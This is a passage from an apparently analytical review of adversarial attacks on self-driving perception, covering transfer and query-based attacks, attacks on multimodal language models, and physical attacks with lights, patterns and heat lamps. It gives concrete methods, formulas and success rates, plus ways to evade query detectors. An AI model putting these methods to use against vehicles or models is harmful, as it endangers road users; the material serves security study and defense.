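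In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose their surrogates by comparing the gradients of a pool of detectors. They started with the least similar pair and kept adding the detector that least resembled those already chosen, until they had four surrogates with quite different designs. They then computed a camouflage for a whole car in a driving simulator, using 60 locations, four kinds of light, distances from 5 to 40 meters and views from all sides.

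When surrogate models are dissimilar, their gradients may point in opposite directions on the same part of the car, such as the door, and a simple average cancels them out. Liu and colleagues divided the car's surface into small squares and rebalanced the gradients within each square so that no single model dominated. They also gave more weight to the models that were hardest to mislead. The success rate on unseen convolutional detectors was 82 percent with the division into squares and 71 percent without it.

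The physical test used a 1:18 scale model of a car wrapped in printed film. An attack counted as successful if the detector's confidence score for the car fell below 50 percent.

| Detectors | Simulation | Scale model |
|---|---|---|
| The four surrogates | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Unseen convolutional detectors | 82.1% | 72.8% |
| Unseen Transformer-based detectors | 80.0% | 70.6% |

Oddly, the attack worked better on detectors it had not trained on. The selection may have put some of the models that were hardest to attack among the surrogates, in which case the high transfer rates partly reflect the vulnerability of the remaining targets. The design also has a small leak, because the unseen detectors came from the same pool and the researchers had already compared their gradients with the surrogates' when choosing the surrogates. Nobody outside a carmaker could include the car's own model in such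 a comparison.

The tests with other sets of surrogates fit the gradient account well. Two closely related detectors did far worse as a pair than two dissimilar ones. Adding a third surrogate and then a fourth improved transfer each time, but a fifth added little because the first four already covered its gradient. In the single-surrogate tests, the detector whose gradient was closer to those of the other detectors gave better transfer.

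Besides lowering the surrogates' output scores, Liu and colleagues disturbed the surrogates' features, the intermediate values from which a network computes its output. Models with different outputs often compute similar features. Without the feature disturbance, the attack's success rate on unseen detectors was 13 to 15 percentage points lower.

### From cloud services to closed multimodal models

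In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) tested transfer attacks on the vision services of major cloud platforms, in a much larger study than that of Papernot and colleagues. Some patterns found in laboratory studies did not hold there. Simple surrogates were not reliably better, and no surrogate architecture was best overall. Demontis and colleagues had derived the preference for simple surrogates from small classifiers and matching data, so the cloud results count against treating it as a general rule.

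Researchers have since turned to multimodal language models, which take images and text as input and answer in text, and which developers have begun to use in experimental driving systems. These models do not choose from a fixed list of labels, so attackers target the image encoder, which turns a picture into features. Their surrogates are public encoders such as CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. The attacker picks a picture or sentence that describes a false scene, then changes the input image until the features the surrogate computes for it resemble those of the false scene.

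*Black-Box Adversarial Attack on Vision Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that makes no queries, because the researchers consider querying a driving system impractical. An auxiliary language model starts from a bad driving decision and writes the false observation and false prediction that would justify it, for example that a red light is green. The attack then alters the image so that its features move closer to those of the false statements. It also tries to reverse the encoder's judgment of whether the scene is safe. On three driving models and several general ones, the attack did 13 percent better on average than earlier methods. The researchers also tested it on real vehicles running models adapted for a road-following task. Route completion fell by 61 percent, and one vehicle drove into an obstacle that carried the attack's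 patches. Because these were experimental vehicles, the crash is evidence about this type of model and not about cars on sale.

Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *PhysPatch*, restricted the change to a patch at a plausible place in the scene. They maximized

Σᵢ sim(φᵢ(x ⊙ (1 − M) + δ ⊙ M), φᵢ(x_tar)),

where φᵢ is the encoder of surrogate *i*, M a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, ⊙ multiplication pixel by pixel, x_tar a picture of the false scene, and sim the similarity of the two sets of features. In the main test the false scene contained a stop sign. They used the first frame from each of 1,000 recorded driving scenes and removed those that already showed one, which left 992 images. The table compares their success rates with those of two earlier methods, DAPatch, which came from research on simpler vision models, and FOA-Attack, which already matched features.

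| Target | DAPatch | FOA-Attack | PhysPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9% | 34.3% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.3% | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.6% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 2.4% | 33.1% | 37.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 1.5% | 14.4% | 15.4% |

Most of the improvement came with feature matching, and the new way of placing and shaping the patch added 1 to 6 points. The targets were general-purpose models that answered questions about recorded street scenes. Guo and colleagues left out specialized driving models such as Dolphins because they considered these too narrow for a general evaluation. That choice is reasonable for a study of multimodal models, but it makes the results weak evidence about cars, because a carmaker would train its model for this narrow task.

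Newer closed models are also vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports success rates of 69.2 percent on Claude 4.6 and 76.5 percent on Claude 4.7. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tests three versions of GPT-5.6, as well as Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, on 1,000 pairs of source and target images each. The average success rate was 66.7 percent, 21.5 points higher than that of the strongest earlier method. On one version of GPT-5.6, success rose from 25.0 to 55.7 percent, so a low rate in an older paper may be due more to a weak attack than to the model's robustness.

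Part of this progress comes from better use of the surrogate. According to *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026), earlier attacks used only the surrogate's final layer and so fitted that model too closely, much as Liu and colleagues found with detectors. The altered images also work outside a programming interface. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples that misled GPT, Gemini and Claude models in their ordinary browser versions. All of these attackers delivered an image file directly to the model. Their success rates are higher than PhysPatch's, but the models and tasks also differ, so the gap does not measure what an attacker loses by using a patch.

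### When surrogate and target share a part

A transfer result is more impressive when the two models have less in common. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) mounted a screen on the back of a simulated car. The screen shows patterns that steer the self-driving car behind it away from its route and toward a destination the attacker chooses. They optimized the patterns for the worst case rather than for the average over viewing conditions. One part of the program improves the pattern while another looks for the background and navigation signals that weaken it most.

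For the black-box test, the researchers computed patterns on one version of a driving model called TCP and showed them to two other versions. All three had the same type of visual backbone, a network called ResNet-34 that turns camera images into features, but differed in the layers that turn features into a path. On the first target, the car completed all four of the attacker's routes. On the second, it completed two and covered 89 percent and 79 percent of the others. The steering followed the intended direction after 73 to 100 percent of pattern changes on the first target and after 71 to 76 percent on the second.

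The attack therefore transferred fully to one target and partially to the other, under conditions that favored transfer. Sun and colleagues say the test represents a software update, after which the attacker's copy of the model no longer matches the victim's. The test is good evidence for that case but weak evidence for a car from another manufacturer, because nothing guarantees a similar backbone, although shared suppliers may make one more likely.

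The attacker in this test had a surrogate and also feedback from the victim's movements. A camera on the lead car records how the victim steers, and the program uses this to pick the next pattern. The attacker never sees the model's output but can still adjust the attack, which would not be possible with a fixed sign. Some of the success may come from these adjustments rather than from transfer.

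### Where transfer breaks

Differences in training data are the hardest to judge from the literature, because most experiments train the surrogate and target on the same data. Awad and colleagues, for example, used surrogates and targets that had all learned from ImageNet, so their transfer rates don't show how well an attack would transfer to a model trained on a carmaker's private recordings.

Differences between the surrogate's labels and the target's can rule out some attacks. COCO, a collection of everyday photographs used to train many public detectors, has a class for stop signs but none for speed limit signs. An attacker who wants a car to display a false speed limit therefore needs a surrogate trained to recognize those signs, and the attack cannot succeed if the car's model has no label for the false sign. Hiding attacks depend less on labels. Liu and colleagues lowered the score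 of every box that overlapped the car being hidden, whatever class the surrogate had assigned to the box, and feature matching also avoids class labels.

An outsider also has to guess how a car's software crops, resizes and sharpens the image before it reaches the model. Even in a public software library, some models rescale pixel values internally, while others need the user to do it first. Awad and colleagues found that for one version of MobileNet, a small public classifier, a change of 1 on the rescaled values equals a change of 128 brightness levels on the usual scale. They added the rescaling step to every model that lacked it before comparing results, which an outsider cannot do for a car.

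Processing the input can weaken an attack even when the attacker has the right model. Sun and colleagues tested their patterns on the same model they had used to compute them, but first passed the input through a filter that smooths high-contrast regions. Successful diversions fell from 13 to 9 out of 14. In the four additional failures, the victim still followed the attacker's route for 98 or 99 percent of its length, so the filter did not really stop the attack.

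The type of detector matters most for attacks that need a precise error. Ju and colleagues tried all six transfers of their camouflage among three detectors that build a bird's-eye view from several cameras. The largest shift in the third frame was 0.13 meters, compared with 0.43 to 0.68 meters on the detectors the camouflage was computed for, and in one case the box moved the wrong way. The researchers suspect this is because the detectors use different methods to convert camera images into the bird's-eye view and calculate the boxes. Lowering a detector's confidence in a car requires a less precise error, which may be why that attack transferred much better in the tests with the scale model.

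Transfer weakens further when the target does a different job from the surrogates. Liu and colleagues computed one camouflage on two detectors and then tested it on segmentation models, which assign a class to every pixel. Average precision, a standard measure of detection quality, fell from 93.8 to 41.5 percent for one of the two detectors. A segmentation model called SAN still outlined the camouflaged car almost as well as the plain one, with the overlap between its outline and the true one falling only from 84.4 to 80.4 percent. When the researchers replaced one of the surrogate detectors with a segmentation model other than SAN, the overlap for SAN fell to 63.2 percent, while the remaining detector's precision rose slightly to 46.6 percent. An attacker can prepare for a second kind of model in the car, but must know or guess that it is there.

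## Attacking by querying the target

Transfer fails when the surrogate differs from the target in a way that affects the attack. An attacker who can query the target avoids this problem by observing how the target responds to each change in the image. The difficulty is the number of queries needed, which ranges from a handful to millions depending on the algorithm and what the target returns.

### Measuring a gradient from outside

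If the target returns a score for every class, the attacker combines the scores into one number *f(x)* that rises as the model gets closer to an error. *ZOO* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) computes *f(x)* from the logarithms of the scores, because a well-trained model often puts nearly all its confidence in one class and the logarithm magnifies small changes in the other scores.

The attacker then makes one pixel value slightly brighter, makes it slightly darker, and compares the results:

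∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ [f(x + h eᵢ) − f(x − h eᵢ)] / 2h,

where eᵢ changes only value *i* and *h* is a small step. This is a finite difference, and it costs two queries per value. A color image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so one gradient costs 301,056 queries. For the larger images that InceptionV3 takes, the cost is 536,406. At 20 milliseconds per query that is about three hours, and an attack may need hundreds of gradients. Chen and colleagues therefore never computed a full one. They updated 128 values at a time, tried the important pixels first and searched at reduced resolution.

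The method used a step size of h = 0.0001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. An ordinary image file can't represent such a small change, because it stores 256 brightness levels, which are about 0.004 apart. The method assumes the attacker can feed exact numbers into the model. Someone uploading photographs has to take much larger steps and gets a rougher estimate.

Ilyas and colleagues, in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once, in random directions:

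∇f(x) ≈ (1 / 2nσ) Σᵢ uᵢ [f(x + σuᵢ) − f(x − σuᵢ)], with i running from 1 to n.

Each uᵢ is a random pattern of noise, and σ sets its strength. The bracket is positive if the pattern raises *f* and negative if the pattern lowers it, so the sum adds helpful patterns and subtracts harmful ones. On average, the result points along the true gradient. The attacker uses it for one step of an ordinary gradient attack, then repeats the process with fresh noise.

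A single such estimate is poor. For *d* pixel values, its cosine with the true gradient is roughly √(n/(n + d)). With n = 50, which takes 100 queries, the cosine is 0.018 for a 224 × 224 image. Reaching 0.3, the cosine assumed for a surrogate in the transfer example, would take about 30,000 queries for one gradient. The attack still works because the errors in successive estimates partly cancel out, while the small correct component adds up over many steps. The researchers estimate that it needs two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than pixel-by-pixel estimation.

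### Working from labels alone

If the target returns only a label, both formulas usually give zero, because a small change to the image rarely changes the label. Ilyas and colleagues got around this by adding random noise to copies of an image and counting how often the target still returned the wrong label. The count works like a confidence score, but each count takes many queries, which helps explain why their label-only attack typically needed 2.7 million.

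Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, did without a score altogether. Their Boundary Attack starts with an image that the model already gets wrong, such as pure noise, and moves it toward the original picture:

1. Take a random step sideways, keeping the same distance from the original.
2. If the model is still wrong, take a small step toward the original.
3. Keep the new image only if the model is still wrong. Otherwise go back and try another direction.

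The image thus moves gradually along the boundary between right and wrong answers. The program adjusts the length of the sideways step so that about half of these steps keep the image on the wrong side.

The final perturbations were about as small as those of white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, a public classifier, the median squared change per pixel value was 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, between the results of two gradient methods (0.75 and 2.2 × 10⁻⁷). But the attack needed 1.2 million queries on average, while the faster of the two gradient methods needed 44 passes through the network. An attacker who only wants a change that people won't notice can stop far sooner. In one targeted example, the picture looked like a clean photograph of a cat after about 10,000 queries, but the model still labeled it a Dalmatian.

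Brendel and colleagues describe autonomous cars as a natural target because outsiders can observe only a car's decisions. The commercial systems they attacked were two online models from Clarifai, which recognize brands and celebrities. These were harder to attack than the public classifiers. Most of the perturbations were several orders of magnitude larger, and the noise was slightly visible in some images.

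Current label-only attacks need far fewer queries. *GuidedRay* (Yuan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared targeted attacks at limits of 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 queries, and its own attack had the highest success rate at all four. GuidedRay moves every pixel value up or down by the same amount, so an attack consists of a list of plus and minus signs and a distance. The hard part is finding any list that leads to the desired label. On ImageNet, signs derived from an unrelated picture led to that label 0.5 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for signs derived from a picture of the desired class. GuidedRay makes many varied lists from pictures of the desired class and tests each with a single query before refining one that works.

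### Random search

An attacker who does see scores can skip the gradient too. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) starts by covering the image with faint vertical stripes that use the full perturbation budget. It then recolors a randomly placed square, queries the target for its scores, and keeps the square if it lowered the model's confidence in the right answer. Squares work well because many image models begin with small square filters, which a compact patch of constant color disturbs more than scattered pixels do. In one test, the attack took 73 queries on average with squares, and 401 when it changed the same number of scattered pixels independently.

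The Square Attack can also beat white-box methods. On a digit classifier trained to resist a different kind of perturbation, a standard gradient attack with 100 restarts left 59.8 percent of the answers correct, while the Square Attack left 16.7 percent. The model's gradients were misleading, so using them worked less well than trying changes and checking the model's answers. A white-box attacker could also run the Square Attack, but a manufacturer who tests a model only with gradient attacks may overestimate its robustness.

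*Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision* (Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach, 2026) describes an attack that uses more computing time to make fewer queries. The attacker trains a tiny network on the target's past answers to predict how well a perturbation will work, then uses those predictions to improve the perturbation 120 times before making the next query. On CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs, the attack needed a median of 50 queries, compared with 67 for the Square Attack. Against a vision transformer on ImageNet, the median was 22.5 percent lower. These gains are modest for seven years, mainly because the Square Attack, from 2019, already needed so few queries.

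| Attack | Target returns | Goal | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finite differences (2017) | All scores | One gradient, 224 × 224 image | 301,056 |
| Boundary Attack (2017) | Label | Any wrong label, smallest change | About 1.2 million on average |
| Random directions (2018) | All scores | Chosen label | Median 11,550 |
| Square Attack (2019) | All scores | Any wrong label | Averages of 31 to 197 on three models |
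| Krone and colleagues (2026) | All scores | Any wrong label, very small images | Median 50 |
| GuidedRay (2026) | Label | Chosen label | Limits of 500 to 5,000 |

The figures up to 2019 are a poor guide to how many queries an attack needs now. The rows also measure different things. GuidedRay's figures are caps on the queries in each attempt, and some attempts fail within them, whereas the medians and averages for the score-based attacks count only successes or come from runs with very high success rates.

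### Starting from a surrogate

A hybrid attack combines a surrogate with queries to the target. Suya and colleagues distinguish two ways to do this. The attacker can use the surrogate to reduce the number of queries, by starting from an adversarial example computed on it or by searching only in directions computed from it. The attacker can also use the target's outputs to improve the surrogate, by retraining it on them or, with several surrogates, by giving more weight to the one whose outputs best match the target's.

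The cosine calculation shows why the first way saves so many queries. If a surrogate's gradient has a cosine of 0.3 with the target's, it provides, without any queries, a direction that would otherwise take about 30,000 queries to estimate. The attacker can then use two queries along that direction to check whether it raises the target's error, which an attacker relying only on transfer never finds out. If it doesn't, the attacker can drop the surrogate and go back to random directions. This is also why the Square Attack improved so much when Suya and colleagues tried transfer before running it.

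Recent hybrid attacks do more preparation before querying the target. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (2026) describes CGAttack, which learns from surrogates what successful perturbations tend to look like, then uses queries to adjust part of what it learned. DifAttack trains a network on pairs of clean and adversarial images to separate the features that mislead models from those that people see, then searches only the misleading features. Both depend on the surrogate resembling the target or on extra training beforehand, so a low query count can leave out much of the work involved.

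### Limits, noise and detection

A cap of 1,000 queries a day would make the 2018 label-only attack take more than seven years, but it would barely slow the Square Attack. Fees would not deter someone using the Square Attack much either. Clarifai's fee of $2.40 per thousand queries applied only after the first 2,500. The Square Attack's highest average on the three models was 197 queries per image. At that rate, an attacker could alter about twelve images for free, and each further image would cost about 47 cents.

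Another defense, proposed in *Thwarting finite difference adversarial attacks with output randomization* (2019), adds random noise to the scores. The finite-difference formula divides by 2h, which amplifies the noise when h is small. With h = 0.0001, noise with a standard deviation of only 0.001 in *f* produces an error of about 7 in every derivative, which can easily hide the true value. The attacker can reduce this error by using larger steps or averaging repeated queries. Brendel and colleagues argue that label-only attacks are less affected, since a little noise in the scores seldom changes which class scores highest.

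The operator can also store recent queries, or short fingerprints of them, and look for near-duplicates. Every algorithm in the table submits hundreds of almost identical pictures, which few honest customers do. An attacker who expects such a detector can make successive queries less alike, spread them over several accounts, or use each refusal to learn what triggers the detector. These tricks require extra queries or make the answers less informative, so the detector may make an attack harder without preventing it. Testing the detector only against attacks that don't try to evade it reveals little about its strength. It is also useless against a pure transfer attack, which submits only one image.

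Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, object to counting all queries alike. Many security systems exist to catch bad content, and a query that gets caught may lead to a suspended account, while one that passes has almost no consequence for the attacker. In existing label-only attacks, queries get caught very often. This is by design in the Boundary Attack, which aims for about half of its sideways steps to land on the side where the model is right. For a content filter, that is the side where it catches the image. The three researchers designed attacks that get caught less often, but these usually need more queries in total.

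A car gives no alarm when it correctly reads a sign that an attacker has altered, so a failed attempt on a private lot wastes only the attacker's time. On a public road, a successful attempt may endanger the attacker if the car brakes or swerves with them inside.

### When a query is a drive past a sign

The table allows two minutes per query because the pace assumed earlier for a car's owner, one drive a minute, leaves little time to turn around and change the sign.

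| Queries | Where the number comes from | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | Median of Krone and colleagues | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 197 | Highest Square Attack average | 6.6 hours |
| 1,000 | Round number | 33 hours |
| 5,000 | GuidedRay's highest limit | 7 days |
| 100,000 | Round number | 139 days |
| 301,056 | One finite-difference gradient | 418 days |

A driver could not carry out the attacks in the top rows, although they look feasible. The attacks that produced the first two numbers need a score for every class, which a dashboard symbol doesn't provide. GuidedRay works with labels but needs exact control of every pixel, which nobody has over a printed sign in changing light.

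Chance makes the problem worse. A service returns the same answer for an image file each time unless it adds noise, but a sign may mislead a car on one drive and fail on the next because the car was a little further to the left. Suppose one design misleads the car on 50 percent of drives and a new one on 60 percent. To tell which is better at the usual 5 percent significance level and 80 percent power, the attacker needs nearly 400 drives past each. At two minutes a drive, this comparison takes about 26 hours, and a search algorithm makes hundreds of comparisons.

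The attacker can use fewer queries by searching over fewer variables. If eight numbers, such as size, position and brightness, describe the whole pattern, a finite-difference gradient takes 16 queries instead of 301,056. The attacker still needs a graded answer to compute the gradient, and gives up most of the patterns that a pixel-by-pixel search could find. An attacker who sees only the dashboard can realistically use drives only to test a few finished patterns from a surrogate and keep the best.

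### Querying a car one owns

An attacker who owns the same model of car as the victim can make queries much faster by feeding images directly to their own car's computer, as Ilyas and colleagues suggested. At an assumed 30 images a second, 100,000 queries would take 56 minutes instead of 139 days.

In *Too Good to Be Safe*, Jing, Tang and colleagues (2021) queried a Tesla Model S to attack the part of its Autopilot software that finds lane markings. They assume the attacker owns a car with the same lane detection as the victim's. They considered searching for an attack with real stickers on the road but rejected this as too laborious and error-prone. Instead, they analyzed the car's firmware until they could read and alter the camera image before it reached the lane detector, and read the detector's output.

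That output, an image of 640 × 416 graded values showing where the detector found a lane, was far more informative than a dashboard symbol. The researchers could use it to measure how strongly each altered picture suggested a false lane. They described the stickers by a few physical quantities and searched over these with general-purpose methods that need no gradient. In all five camera scenes they tried, including an underground garage, they found inconspicuous marks that made the detector report a lane where it had reported none.

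They then put stickers on a real road. With automatic steering on and nobody intervening, the car followed the false lane across an intersection at an average speed above 40 km/h and ended up 5.1 meters to the side, in the oncoming lane. Tesla confirmed that the attack can change the car's behavior in this mode, stressed that drivers must stay fully attentive, and mentioned no plan for a fix.

Jing and colleagues also argue that a driver would have no time to react, since the car takes 0.918 seconds to move 5.1 meters sideways and people take 1.20 to 1.35 seconds to respond to a surprise. But 0.918 seconds is exactly how long a car at 40 km/h would take if it were already traveling at 30 degrees to the road. A car that first has to turn would take longer, so the driver may have more time than the comparison suggests, perhaps enough to react. The swerve itself doesn't depend on this argument.

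The search was black-box in that it used no weights or gradients. But the researchers had access that a passer-by lacks. They had a car, the skill to take its software apart, and control over what the lane detector received. They also found a file in the car that described the network's layers, and used it to work out the size of the output. This knowledge makes them gray-box attackers by the definitions used here, even though the search itself did not use the architecture.

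Once the search is finished, however, anyone can place the stickers, without tampering with the victim's car. The attacker needs the demanding access only during preparation, and only to one car. It is less certain that the result carries over to other cars, because the experiments used a single Model S with software from 2018. They support the assumption about other cars of that model only as far as those cars run the same lane detector. A software update could also change the detector between the preparation and the attack.

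### Querying one car to attack another

Wang and Liu (2025) write in *Robustness of LLM-enabled vehicle trajectory prediction under data security threats* that manufacturers increasingly use common platforms based on language models. They say an attacker might therefore be able to query the target by operating another vehicle with the same or a similar model. They cite no source for this and did not test it.

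They trained versions of Llama 2, an open language model from Meta, to read a written description of highway traffic and predict a vehicle's position over the next four seconds. The experiments involved no car. The attacker could change one number in the description, such as a neighboring vehicle's speed, by up to 10 percent. A search with five candidates and at most ten rounds, roughly 50 queries, increased the average position error at four seconds from 0.70 to 0.90 meters. The score for predicting lane changes fell from 92 to 81 out of 100, while random changes of the same size had little effect.

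The search uses how far each prediction is from the truth to choose its next change. A person driving another car with the same platform sees neither the description the model receives nor the prediction it returns. They would first need the kind of access that Jing and colleagues had to work to get.

The phrase "same or similar" also covers two different attacks. If both cars run identical weights and process their inputs in the same way, querying one amounts to querying the other. If the models are merely similar, the car being queried is a surrogate for the target, and the attack has to transfer. Two models built on the same base model may fit either case. When Wang and Liu stopped training the same Llama model after 4,500 steps instead of 7,000, the attack lowered its lane-change score by 7 percent instead of 12. They did not test whether a change found on one version also misled the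 other, which they would need to do to support their claim about similar models.

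## Physical attacks that depend little on the model

An attacker doesn't need to know which model a car runs if they can interfere with the sensor that supplies the model's input. The sensor captures and processes the scene, and the model detects objects in the resulting image. Optimized stickers and posters target the model, so their success depends on how its developers trained it. But if the attacker can make the sensor omit a pedestrian from the image, the model can't detect that pedestrian, whatever its weights are. Attackers may also be able to influence driving systems built on language models by placing written instructions in the scene, because nearly all such models tend to follow them.

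### Flashing lights

In sixteen documented crashes, Teslas with Autopilot engaged hit parked emergency vehicles. Investigators named driver distraction as a primary cause. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) asked whether the flashing lights could have contributed. They mounted emergency lights on ordinary cars and filmed them with seven driver assistance cameras: one in a Tesla Model 3, one in a car from an unnamed manufacturer, and five retail devices. They ran the recordings through four public detectors.

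In the Tesla recording, the detectors' confidence that a car was present stayed above 0.9 while the lights were off. With the lights on, it fluctuated, and for three of the detectors it fell below 0.4 at times. In one pair of frames, it was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. In a recording from one of the retail devices, the confidence of all four detectors oscillated at the same frequency that a light sensor measured at the lamps, so the flashes almost certainly caused the fluctuations. Darkness made the effect much stronger. One detector's lowest confidence was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in the dark.

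An attacker needs only a lamp and a dark road, and no knowledge of the camera or the model. The evidence about cars is indirect because the researchers had no access to the cars' own detectors. All four public detectors were trained on COCO, so their agreement may partly reflect a shared gap in training data. Feldman and colleagues found no large collection of pictures of emergency lights at night and had to create one. Their remedy, which included retraining on this collection, raised average confidence by 0.20 on two detectors. A carmaker with many night recordings of police cars may have a more robust model.

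The US road safety agency NHTSA told the researchers that it knew of some driver assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights. The problem therefore extends beyond public detectors, although the agency did not name the systems or the cause. Tesla replied that adversarial changes to the environment are outside the scope of its bug bounty program.

### Cameras that merge exposures

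Many cameras take several exposures of different lengths and merge them, so that both the bright and the dark parts of a scene stay visible. Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Attack*, disrupt this with pulsed light. The camera's output is

image = H(X₁ + Q₁, …, Xₙ + Qₙ),

where X_b is the light that exposure *b* would normally record, Q_b is the light the attacker adds to it, and H is the manufacturer's undisclosed merging procedure. H relies on the lighting staying the same from one exposure to the next. Pulses can hit one exposure and miss another, and H then has to combine pictures that contradict each other. The attacker doesn't need to know H or match the camera's timing exactly.

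The results varied greatly between cameras. On an iPhone 16 Pro, half of the frames were at least 80 percent darker than under a steady lamp of the same measured brightness, and on a Wyze security camera about a third were. The Wyze camera also switched on its own night lighting in all ten trials of the attack but in none of the trials with steady or randomly timed light. Other cameras produced brighter images or lost contrast in places. An attacker can't predict which of these effects will occur without testing the particular camera. Merging exposures may not fully explain the darkening, since 27 to 30 percent of frames from a comparison camera that did not merge them still lost at least half their brightness, though only 1 to 6 percent lost 80 percent or more.

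Domeke and colleagues tested a comma 3X, a device that runs the driver assistance software openpilot, in a parked car with the lamp three meters in front of the camera. The image of a traffic cone lost at least half its brightness in 23 percent of frames, while the images of a pedestrian and a speed limit sign became brighter, with glare around them. When an object stood in front of the car, the display showed a blocked path without the pulses and no path at all with them. The researchers did not observe the software's internal state, so they can't tell whether it failed to detect the cone.

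Distance and daylight limit the attack. In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about 10 meters, and in daytime it stayed below about 8 percent even at the closest range. A car at 50 km/h covers 10 meters in 0.7 seconds, so a roadside lamp has very little time to work. A lamp on the vehicle ahead could stay in range. The attacker must also know that the camera takes its exposures one after another. The attack does not cover newer sensors that capture them simultaneously.

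### Repeated patterns and stereo depth

A stereo system estimates distance from two cameras mounted side by side. It finds the same point in both images and measures the shift between them, called the disparity *d*. Distance is inversely proportional to *d*, so nearby objects shift more than distant ones. For each pixel *x*, the software picks the disparity with the lowest matching cost C(x, d), which measures how poorly the two image regions agree. *DepthVanish* (2025) gives the reason why repetition causes trouble:

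C(x, d) ≈ C(x, d + ns) for every whole number n,

where *s* is the spacing of the repeated pattern in the image. One stripe looks like the next, so several disparities fit equally well. Suppose an object 10 meters away has a disparity of 20 pixels and the pattern repeats every 5 pixels. If the software matches each stripe with its neighbor, it gets a disparity of 25 or 15 pixels and places the object at 8 or 13.3 meters.

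The ambiguity comes from the geometry, so it may affect both conventional algorithms and neural networks. A team led by Sara Rampazzi found it in several sensors, algorithms and AI models, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026). When the researchers projected a repeating pattern onto the back of a vehicle, an autonomous vehicle's perception system misjudged part of it as close enough to trigger a response such as braking. They used a real vehicle at a closed test site. The university's account contains no success rates, so it shows that the weakness is widespread among the systems tested but not how reliably an attacker could use it.

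It is less clear how much of the scene the pattern must cover. The Florida team found that a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. In *DepthVanish*, however, simply repeating a pattern inside a patch had almost no effect, and the system estimated 7.1 meters for a patch that was 7 meters away. The surroundings of a patch can help the software choose the right match, which may be why *DepthVanish* then optimizes the pattern's structure. This optimization makes the attack depend somewhat on the model again.

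An attacker must know that the car measures distance with two cameras, because a single camera has no second image to match. The size of the error also depends on the spacing of the pattern relative to the distance between the cameras, so an attacker who wants a particular error needs to know roughly how the cameras are mounted. An earlier attack, *DoubleStar* (2022), combined weaknesses in stereo matching with lens flare to create false obstacles from long range. The Florida researchers note that fences and other regular structures can cause the same errors without any attacker.

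### Heat sources and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras detect people and animals in darkness and fog by the infrared radiation their warm bodies emit. In *The Heat is On*, Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) found three weaknesses in how these cameras produce an image and exploited all three with a $20 terrarium heat lamp.

The simplest concerns contrast. A thermal sensor records thousands of intensity levels, which the camera compresses to 256 for display. Automotive cameras usually do this in a way that preserves detail, but in scenes with very varied temperatures the procedure can reduce to a plain linear stretch:

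output ≈ 255 · (I − I_min) / (I_max − I_min),

apart from a constant factor. Here I is the recorded intensity of a pixel, and I_min and I_max are the lowest and highest intensities anywhere in the image. Take a pedestrian at 3,000 in a scene that ranges from 2,000 to 4,000. The output is about 127, a medium gray. If a hot lamp raises the maximum to 12,000, the pedestrian's output drops to about 25 and nearly disappears into the background. The lamp can be anywhere in view because it changes the scale for the whole image. In measurements on one camera, it made a pedestrian 91 percent fainter from 2 meters away and still 50 percent fainter from 20.

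Another weakness is calibration, in which the camera regularly estimates its sensor's errors and subtracts them from later images. If a hot object is in view at the time, the camera treats part of its heat as an error, and a dark shape remains after the object is gone, until the next calibration. The shape took about half a minute to develop fully on one camera and almost three minutes on another. The last weakness is that reflections inside the lens produce a second image of the heat source on the opposite side of the picture. In an ordinary camera, such a reflection usually takes the shape of the aperture, but here it keeps the shape of the source, so a source shaped like a person produces a false image of a pedestrian.

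Bhupathiraju and colleagues first added these effects to recorded images and tested three detectors they had adapted to thermal images. With a hot enough lamp, average precision for pedestrians fell from 0.30, 0.35 and 0.73 to below 0.1 on all three. In driving tests at up to 40 km/h, the systems missed up to 100 percent of pedestrians, and attempts to create false obstacles succeeded up to 91 percent of the time. The model still made some difference. In detecting cars, YOLOv8 lost less of its precision than YOLOv5, which the researchers attribute to training on images with varied contrast.

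Rampazzi, who also worked on this study, explains in heise online's *Study: How thermal cameras in autonomous vehicles can be tricked* that the data are altered inside the sensor, before they reach the car. The attacker needs no access to the detector but does need to know how the camera adjusts contrast and when it calibrates. Data sheets contain some of this information, and an attacker can buy a similar camera and measure the rest. The researchers' corrections to the processing reduced the loss of precision from 50 percent to 4 percent, so a manufacturer could fix much of this in the camera.

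### Near-infrared light on traffic signs

Many camera sensors also respond to near-infrared light, which people can't see. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2026) used an infrared flashlight and a printed film to project patterns onto traffic signs. Success rates reached 100 percent in tests across various lighting conditions, distances and angles, including tests from a vehicle moving at up to 30 km/h. They could also choose in advance which wrong label a sign would receive, which earlier attacks with infrared lasers could not do reliably.

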